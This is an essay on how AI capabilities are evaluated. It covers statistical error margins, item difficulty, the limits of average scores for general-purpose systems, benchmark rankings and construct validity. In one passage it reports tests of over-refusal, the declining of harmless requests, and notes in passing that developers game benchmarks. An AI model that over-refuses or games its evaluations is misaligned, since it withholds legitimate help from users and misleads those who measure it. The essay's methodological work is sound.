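# The Case for Rigorous Evaluation of General AI Capabilities

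## What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, grades the answers by a fixed rule and reports the result, usually as a percentage. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside groups repeat them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) notes that European Union law now relies on them in places. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item.

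### From item to score

An evaluation in *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, has three parts: a dataset of items with target answers, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that grades it. The introductory example uses the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target answer is "pantry".

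The solver adds an instruction to the item to reason step by step, calls the model for an answer, then has the model criticise and revise that answer. The reply may run to a paragraph, so comparing it letter by letter with the target, "pantry", would mark many correct replies wrong. The scorer therefore uses a model to check whether the reply agrees with the target. It gives each item a 1 or a 0, and the average over all items is the aggregate score.

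Each of these choices can change the score. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial*, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another grader. Carro and colleagues advise against self-grading because models tend to favour their own output.

The surrounding software matters even more when the task takes many steps. In the tutorial's example, a security exercise, the model must find a hidden string of text on a Linux machine. The solver is a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. This one lets the model run commands and Python code, allows three submissions and stops after thirty messages. With only one submission, the same model could do no better on the same items and might do worse. A score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, which includes the company that hosts it. *Best Practice*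 (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

### The confidence interval

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right. Another hundred items of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval puts a size on "slightly". Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, imagined pool of similar questions. The standard error is roughly how far the observed average tends to stray from the average over the whole pool. For items marked right or wrong it is

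$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the observed average and $n$ the number of items. With 80% on 100 items it comes to 0.04, or four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so here it runs from about 72% to 88%. If an evaluator drew fresh sets of items over and over and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the pool's true average.

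The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. A score of 80% on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, has a margin of about six points either way. The same score on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, has a margin of about one point.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may well get several questions wrong. When Miller corrected for this using real models, the standard error on DROP was three times as large as the simple formula gave. Small leads on a leaderboard also may not reflect a real difference between models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, re-analyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third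 of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

Evaluators also choose what the interval refers to. *New Report* (2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report on statistical models for evaluation, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the population. Neither kind of interval accounts for the possibility that the test uses the wrong questions, so a one-point margin on school mathematics does not help predict how well a model will do at bookkeeping.

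### Performance and capability

A driving test records a candidate's performance on one morning, over a few miles of road near the test centre. The licence is for driving safely on other roads too, in the rain and with distracting passengers. The test result can misrepresent that wider ability, because a good driver may fail from nerves and a poor one may pass after rehearsing the examiner's usual route.

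Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, using the terms performance and competence, and cognitive scientists have used it since. AI researchers usually use the word capability for a property of a system that determines which tasks it can do, as distinct from its score on one test. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, cites a stricter definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes. The definition also allows for a model that has a capability but fails under poor conditions, as a nervous driver might.

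A success can mislead, as in the example of Hannah's sweater. A system that tracked the sweater and ignored Hannah would also answer "pantry". To distinguish that system from one that can follow what people believe, a test needs an item in which the person has a false belief and so looks in the wrong place. A failure can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model, one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, which cannot reply in the format that a false-belief test requires. The probabilities it assigns to the possible endings may still show that it has the relevant competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers almost always doubt a language model's successes but take its failures at face value.

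*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to illustrate the difference between reporting performance and reporting capability. A performance-oriented report gives the percentage of mazes that a system solved, while a capability-oriented report might give the largest maze that it solves reliably. Replacing half the mazes with easier ones raises the percentage even though the system hasn't changed, but the largest size it solves reliably should stay the same. Burden acknowledges that the capability-oriented report is harder to produce, because the evaluator has to know what makes a maze difficult and how difficulty affects success.

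### The logistic curve

The usual way to connect difficulty with success is the logistic curve. It places a system's ability $\theta$ and an item's difficulty $b$ on the same scale and turns the gap between them into a probability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

| Ability minus difficulty | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
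| +1 | 73% |
| +2 | 88% |
| +3 | 95% |

When a system's ability equals an item's difficulty, it succeeds half the time. The probability curve is steepest at that point and flattens at both ends. One extra unit of ability raises the probability of success by 23 points if the system's ability starts equal to the item's difficulty, but by only about three points if it starts three units higher. A test therefore separates two systems best when the difficulty of its items is close to the systems' ability. A difference in ability hardly changes the score on items that are far too easy or far too hard.

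Evaluators also use the curve to find the difficulty at which a system has a given probability of success. The best-known example is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time of the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Human completion time serves as the measure of difficulty, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (Fox) shows METR's time horizon chart at 80% reliability. The horizons there are shorter because, on the logistic curve, an item that a system solves 80% of the time lies about 1.4 units below the system's ability.

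All this requires a reliable measure of difficulty, and human intuition may not provide one. NIST estimated the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, from the answers of 22 language models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

### Specialised and general-purpose systems

For much of AI's history, evaluators could ignore most of this. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two tests that changed the field's direction. In 1987, a US defence research agency's speech-to-text benchmark showed that the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistics, and funding fell. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and funding and attention returned. Each test covered a single task and was given to systems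 built for that task.

The test for a specialised system can be a sample of its job. The owner of a machine that reads postcodes on envelopes can run it on a few thousand envelopes from the sorting office, count the errors, and get a fair estimate of next month's error rate, provided next month's post is similar. Performance and capability are nearly the same here because nobody will ask the machine to do anything else. Even narrow tasks can raise puzzles, though, and Burden asks what we should make of a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur.

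A general-purpose AI system is one that people use for many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not plan for. Users also combine tasks freely; Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin. If requests vary along just six dimensions (language, subject, length and so on) with ten settings each, there are a million combinations, and every further dimension multiplies the number by ten. No benchmark covers all these combinations, and nobody knows in advance how often each will come up in use, which is the basis for the argument against relying on an average.

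An evaluator cannot assume that a system that succeeds on hard tasks will also succeed on easy ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe the capabilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at a simpler one. Hernández-Orallo (2017) concluded that evaluators should assess specialised systems by task and general ones by ability.

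### Four uses of a result

Burden argues that people evaluate a system to predict what it will do outside the test. They mainly use the results to compare systems, decide where to rely on one, forecast progress, and determine whether a system has reached a capability threshold, a level that triggers safeguards or legal duties.

Comparing systems demands the least of an evaluation, because only their order matters. But the order depends on what the score includes. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A firm that used the overall ranking to choose a model for writing code would pick the one that scored lower on software engineering.

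Someone deciding where to rely on a system needs to know its success rate on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The same two models scored highest, averaging 65%. That figure is much closer to the job than a benchmark score, but a manager would still need to find out which tasks account for the missing 35%.

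A forecast needs a measure that keeps its meaning from one year to the next. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their forecasts because of it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They summarise the estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

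That estimate also bears on a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets the evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Two falls well inside the estimated range of 1.3 to 3, so the measurement alone can hardly settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Outsiders also can't check much of the measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

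When an evaluation is used to check a threshold, missing a capability may also be far worse than raising a false alarm. The International Network's guide therefore suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

### Leading systems in late 2026

METR updated its time-horizon measurements on 20 November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, a length that doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Anthropic's newest model as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer.

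AI models still lag on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks in November. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The METR update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

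## Why an average score says less about a general system

The argument against relying on an average score for a general-purpose system runs as follows:

1. A score depends on the items in the test as well as on the system.
2. People use a general-purpose system for tasks unlike those in the test.
3. The more a system can do, the more varied its test has to be, and the average over a more varied test is harder to interpret.
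4. So as systems become more general, an average predicts less about any particular task, just as more decisions come to depend on it.

An average score depends on which items are in the test, and this is a matter of arithmetic. It is an empirical question whether people use systems for tasks the tests don't cover, and whether more decisions now depend on scores, though the laws and company policies that refer to evaluations leave little doubt about the second. The claim that the average of a more varied test is harder to interpret is partly logical and partly empirical. A test of more abilities needs more kinds of item, but its average becomes hard to interpret only if systems are good at different things. If the system that was better at law were always better at chemistry and wedding planning too, one number would describe each system well enough. Much of the disagreement over average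 scores is about how close this is to being true.

Parts of the argument are older than today's chatbots. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compared tests of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They accepted that benchmarks are useful but objected to presenting any finite set of tasks as a measure of general ability. The main early statement of the wider argument is a policy article in *Science*, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023). It adds that the problem gets worse as capabilities broaden, because benchmarks have to become more diverse to keep up.

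### The mix of items

Suppose two systems take a test made up of easy and hard items. System A solves 95% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones. System B solves 80% and 60%. If the test has equal numbers of each, both systems average 70%. Other mixes separate them:

| Mix of items | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 85% | 76% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 70% | 70% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 55% | 64% |

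If $e$ is the share of easy items, A's lead in percentage points is $30e - 15$. A can therefore score anywhere from 15 points ahead of B to 15 points behind, depending on the share of easy items, which the test's makers may have chosen with little thought. A firm with mostly routine work should pick A and one with mostly hard work should pick B, but neither can tell this from the published 70%. A larger test with the same mix wouldn't help, since it would only narrow the confidence interval around 70% for both systems.

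A and B could not trade places like this on the logistic curve, because it gives each system a single ability, and the system with more of it has the better chance on every item, easy or hard. This can only happen if the systems differ in at least two ways, perhaps because A is more careful and B knows more.

In Burnell and colleagues' best-known example, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. When researchers broke the result down, they found that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same system would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces. In another of their examples, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found. Averages can therefore mislead even when a system does a single job, and a general system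 has many more groups of items on which performance can differ.

Generality also makes the weights in an average harder to justify. BIG-bench, a language-model benchmark with more than 200 tasks, gave a task on understanding sports as much influence on the overall score as one on causal reasoning. Equal weighting is also a choice of weights, but researchers have paid it little attention. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point out that it implicitly treats every item as equally valuable. They model a benchmark as an incentive scheme in which developers put their effort where the score rewards it. How much a benchmark serves the public then depends on how well its items match what society values, how easily developers can improve on them, and how much performance on them varies.

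Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often the better system changes from item to item, using three successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Firms that build software on such a model have to switch to a newer one when the vendor retires it, and they usually decide by comparing average scores. Xu and Wu ran each model 50 times on each of 900 items to get a success rate for each item. They counted an item as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant.

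| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
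| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade improved results on some items and worsened them on others. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because the same procedure found no changes when Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the models' labels. A firm whose requests resembled the 8.3% of instruction-following items that got worse would have had worse results after an upgrade that raised the average. But part of the change was only in formatting. The 3.9-point drop in instruction following shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring allowed small departures from the required layout.

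These figures probably overstate how much an average hides on a typical benchmark. More than half the items in every row stayed practically the same. Xu and Wu also picked tests on which the models' results could still change, requiring that some model get each of at least 35% of the items right only part of the time. The share was between 7% and 27% on three better-known benchmarks that they rejected.

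### Coverage

The growth in task combinations limits what any test can cover, as Burden points out. With $d$ dimensions of $k$ settings each, a test with one item for every combination needs

$$N = k^d$$

items. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. With ten settings per dimension, that is enough for one question on every combination of four dimensions. It could reach at most 1.4% of the combinations of six dimensions, and 0.014% of the combinations of eight. Developers face the same growth when they collect training data, so the tasks that a test leaves out may be ones for which the system has had little preparation.

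Even good benchmarks have gaps that are easy to find. Burden examines HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which he considers one of the better ones. It covers a broad range of tasks, and its makers tested more than 30 models on it under standard conditions. But it tests sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) only on English film reviews, and summarising only on news articles. A model that does well on both might also be able to judge the tone of a complaint to a bank or summarise an academic paper, but the scores are weak evidence that it can. HELM's makers acknowledge such limits and have asked for more varied material.

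The exponential growth doesn't apply to the average itself, though. Miller's formula for the standard error has no term for the number of dimensions. If a company draws 2,500 requests at random from its own work and grades the answers, it will know the model's average success rate to within about two points, whether the requests vary in three ways or thirty. An average is therefore a perfectly good measure for anyone who has a random sample of the tasks they care about. The difficulty is in getting one, as Burden's formula for average performance makes clear. Written as a sum over all possible items, it is

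$$\Psi = \sum_{\mu} p(\mu)\,\psi(\mu)$$

where $\psi(\mu)$ is the system's expected result on item $\mu$ and $p(\mu)$ is how often that item comes up. For the machine that reads postcodes, $p$ is the post and changes little. With a general-purpose system each user has a different $p$, and it changes as people discover new things to do with the system. A developer that publishes one average for everybody has to choose a single $p$, which may match nobody's.

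Predicting success on a particular kind of task is harder than estimating an average. The curse of dimensionality applies here, at least in the worst case, where results on one combination of settings don't help predict results on similar ones. An evaluator would then need a million items to cover six dimensions with ten settings each. Suppose instead that Latin made every task harder by one fixed amount, length by another, and so on. The evaluator could then measure about 60 settings instead of a million combinations, and add their effects to predict the rest. Burden similarly argues that a test would not have to include everything if it identified what makes tasks difficult and how that affects success. He therefore disagrees with Raji and colleagues about the main problem with benchmarks. They emphasise that no benchmark can be broad enough, whereas he puts more blame on leaderboards,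 which reward developers for raising a score until it no longer reflects the underlying ability.

Real systems are unlikely to be as orderly as the Latin example. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that models that can solve research-level mathematics problems have also answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. No one could have predicted that mistake from a sensible scale of mathematical difficulty. Some rules connecting tasks to success may still hold well enough to be useful, and researchers have begun to test whether such rules can predict success on single items.

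### Reporting more than the average

Burnell and colleagues wanted evaluators to publish the information that averaging throws away. They made four recommendations:

- Break results down by the features of the items that affect performance, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with them.
- Release every system's result on every item.
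- Publish the details of the items, including their labels, so that others can do their own analysis.

When they wrote, few researchers did this. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They blame a culture of competing for the top of leaderboards, along with conference page limits and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first.

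Item-level results can reveal problems that an average would hide. One image classifier was excellent at recognising ships and horses, but researchers found that it had learned to rely on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. In a test of spatial reasoning, a breakdown by concept showed that systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on those about top and bottom, which gave their developers something specific to work on.

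Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down a score has drawbacks. Someone has to label the items, and small groups of items produce chance findings. If a model gets 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 items, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. If the benchmark is split into 50 groups of 20, the margin for a group with the same score is nearly 18 points. An evaluator who checks all 50 groups at the usual 5% level should expect two or three to look unusual by luck alone. They recommend using large and diverse tests, choosing the important features in advance, and correcting for the number of comparisons. This advice is sound, but it makes a careful breakdown considerably more work than an average.

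Evaluation practice has changed less than the tools have. HELM's makers released item-level results for a variety of models, which Burnell and colleagues cited as proof that such releases are feasible. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. But the same paper reports that evaluators still routinely discard such data once they have computed the average, which limits other research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, had to use average scores because item-level results were unavailable for many of the benchmarks.

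### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, offers the best defence of simple scores, though he agrees with most of the criticism. Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, and that the scores themselves matter less. In an essay of the same title for the institute, he lists the familiar complaints that developers game benchmarks, models exploit quirks in the data, and results fail to carry over to the real world. "All of this is true," he writes. Quanta Magazine, which interviewed him in October 2026, summarises his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked despite breaking the rules of statistics.

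ImageNet guided real improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade, even though researchers broke the statistical rule of keeping test data hidden. They put the data online, where thousands of competing teams used it to choose between designs. That should have produced models that did well on the test and nowhere else. When researchers checked afterwards, the order of models on ImageNet largely matched their order on other collections of images, even CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten categories. For the most demanding check, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

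A harder test may lower every model's score without changing their ranking. On the logistic curve, making all the items harder has this effect. The ranking is often all researchers need. A team choosing between two neural network designs needs to know which is better, and it doesn't much matter whether the winner gets 76% or 85%. This also explains how benchmarks could drive so much progress while being poor guides to performance elsewhere.

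### Rankings of language models

Hardt does not claim that this stability carries over to language models. One reason is that developers train them on huge and often secret collections of text, so a weaker model may simply have been better prepared for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect by comparing the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. The average for the models as released was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even pairs of mathematics tests reached only 0.55.

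The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on practice questions for each benchmark and retested them. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs of models, and for mathematics tests it rose to 0.84. This is good evidence for Hardt's side. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from unequal preparation, and one factor explains most of the differences in scores, which weakens the claim that models are good at very different things.

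The evidence is limited, though, because the largest model had 14 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. The procedure also compares what models could do after training, and Zhang and colleagues intend it for people who will adapt a model to a particular task. A firm that uses a model without adapting it gets only the preparation the developer gave it, so the less consistent ranking is the relevant one for that firm.

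When a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, much as an election combines votes, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Some leaderboards use win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that each model wins. Suppose that model X beats model Y on three tasks out of five, so X leads by 60% to 40%. A weak model, Z, is then added, which comes last on those three tasks but finishes between Y and X on the other two. X wins six of its ten comparisons and stays at 60%, while Y wins seven of its ten and moves into first place with 70%. Z wins only 20% of its comparisons, but adding it reverses the order of X and Y even though neither of them has changed.

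A plain average of scores avoids this problem because adding a model does not change the other models' scores, but it is still sensitive to the mix of items. According to Hardt, more diverse tasks in general unavoidably make a combined ranking more sensitive to changes that should not matter. Some sets of results may be structured in a way that avoids this trade-off. In voting theory, majority rule gives a consistent order if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter's ranking has a single peak and falls on both sides. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports this kind of single-peaked structure in HELM's results for MMLU.

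Hardt worries most about grading. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, evaluators increasingly use other models as judges, despite their bias towards their own output. Statistical methods can correct this bias with a few human grades. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

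His defence is strong, then, for comparing systems when the models have had similar preparation and the test covers one kind of task. Burden largely agrees, since he also thinks benchmarks are useful for comparing models and tracking progress. The defence is less useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a system. A manager who knew only which model came first on Epoch's office tasks, for example, would not have known how far the leading models fell short. Forecasters and regulators need to know how well a system performs as well as where it ranks. A model can rank first on a test of dangerous capabilities whether it solves a tenth of the items or all of them, and a threshold exists to separate those two cases.

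## Defining the capability and checking that the test measures it

A high score on a reasoning test is evidence of reasoning only if the test measures reasoning. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which cannot be observed directly, and neither can AI capabilities. Evaluators can check whether a test covers the content of the ability, whether its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same ability, and whether they are independent of scores on tests of different abilities. Reasoning is a good ability to try these checks on because many benchmarks are said to measure it and people use the word to mean several things.

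### From a word to a test

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. For GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score is good evidence that a model can do school mathematics, but concluding that it is good at logic requires a further argument.

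Definitions of reasoning differ a good deal. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as solving new problems without relying only on learned habits. This includes deduction, induction, planning, working out what other people believe, and inferring an unstated rule from feedback. The paper treats mathematics as a separate ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles. It includes mathematics, deduction, induction, analogy and abduction (finding the best explanation for a set of observations), but puts planning and working out what other people believe in other categories.

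The choice of definition can reverse the verdict on a model. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 full marks for arithmetic, which in their scheme includes word problems much like GSM8K's, and zero for reasoning. Nguyen argues that many disputes about whether AI is intelligent also come from differing definitions. Researchers who called GPT-4 an early form of general intelligence were impressed by how broadly it performed, whereas Yann LeCun, who ranks AI systems below a house cat, was thinking of planning and reasoning.

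A testable definition therefore has to state what it leaves out. Bean and colleagues suggest defining a capability by what it is not when there is no agreed positive definition. For example, repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. For deduction, an evaluator might settle on "reaching conclusions that follow from facts given in the question, on problems the model has not seen". The test items must then supply the facts, the answers must follow from them, and the problems must be new to the model.

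### Coverage of the content

GSM8K covers one of the five kinds of reasoning on DeepMind's list, but a collection of tests can cover a much wider range. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) grouped reasoning benchmarks on school and competition mathematics, law-school admission puzzles, legal arguments, common sense, and gaps in data tables. None of these tests was designed to measure analogy.

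A test can also measure skills other than the one it is meant to measure. GSM8K's makers say its difficulty comes from reading comprehension as well as logic, and its problems also require arithmetic. A model that reasons well but misreads a question or makes an arithmetic error gets no credit. Bean and colleagues recommend scoring the mathematical expression instead of the final number. They also recommend rating how much of each skill every problem demands, which researchers have done for 20 benchmarks.

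Sometimes a test unintentionally rewards guessing what the grader will accept. The instructions for bAbI, a set of short puzzles, call for a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 items that Desai and colleagues used require a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that follows the instructions is marked wrong. Of the 53 models tested, 47 scored zero on all 52 items.

The choice of questions matters even within a narrow subject. AIME is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark that uses AIME questions will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models have struggled with.

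### Agreement and independence

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods. Two measurements of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ, and more closely than measurements of different traits do. Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and compared how the rest ranked the models.

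They also asked whether one ability or two better predicted the answers to each pair of tests. They fitted a logistic curve to part of the data, once with a single ability per model for both tests and once with a separate ability for each. They then predicted the held-out answers and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. The quantity of interest is

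$$\Delta AUC = AUC_{\text{two abilities}} - AUC_{\text{one ability}}$$

A value near zero means that one ability explains both tests about as well as two separate abilities would. The results include tests of refusal, which check that a model turns down harmful requests, and tests of over-refusal, which check that it doesn't turn down harmless ones.

| Pair of tests | Gain from assuming two abilities |
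|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Reasoning passes the check for agreement, because the tests rank models similarly and adding a second ability barely improves the fit. It fails the check for independence, because a second ability helps no more for a reasoning test and a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. Refusal and over-refusal are much more clearly separate, as the tests' designers intended, and models that score well on one tend to score badly on the other. But a single trait, caution, might explain both scores. The one-ability curve cannot represent a trait that raises one score while lowering the other, which may account for part of the large gain from adding a second ability.

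Tests can also agree because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found that, across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model graded the test, the format effect grew and a shared subject no longer predicted agreement. An evaluator who validates a new multiple-choice test against an old one may therefore be measuring skill at multiple choice.

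The same comparisons can expose a mislabelled test. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlate more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

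Reasoning and knowledge could be separate abilities in a language model even if scores on them rise together. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but they are different traits. Model size could similarly raise both scores, since the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and bigger models tend to be better at most things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor and suggest doing so in future work. For now, a high score on one of these reasoning tests is a sign of a capable model, but weak evidence that it is good at reasoning in particular.

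### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark makers run such checks. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. They then used a language model to screen for papers that tested language models' capabilities, introduced a benchmark with results, and used only text and images, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts coded each benchmark on what it set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

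| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gave no definition of what they measured | 21.8% |
| Gave a contested definition | 47.8% of those that gave one |
| Chose items at least partly because they were easy to get | 39.3% |
| Reused items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Made no comparison with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 64.8% |
| Reported no uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |
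| Offered no evidence of construct validity | 46.6% |

Together, the first two rows mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that is widely agreed. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the phenomenon, including what it excludes, and measure its parts separately.
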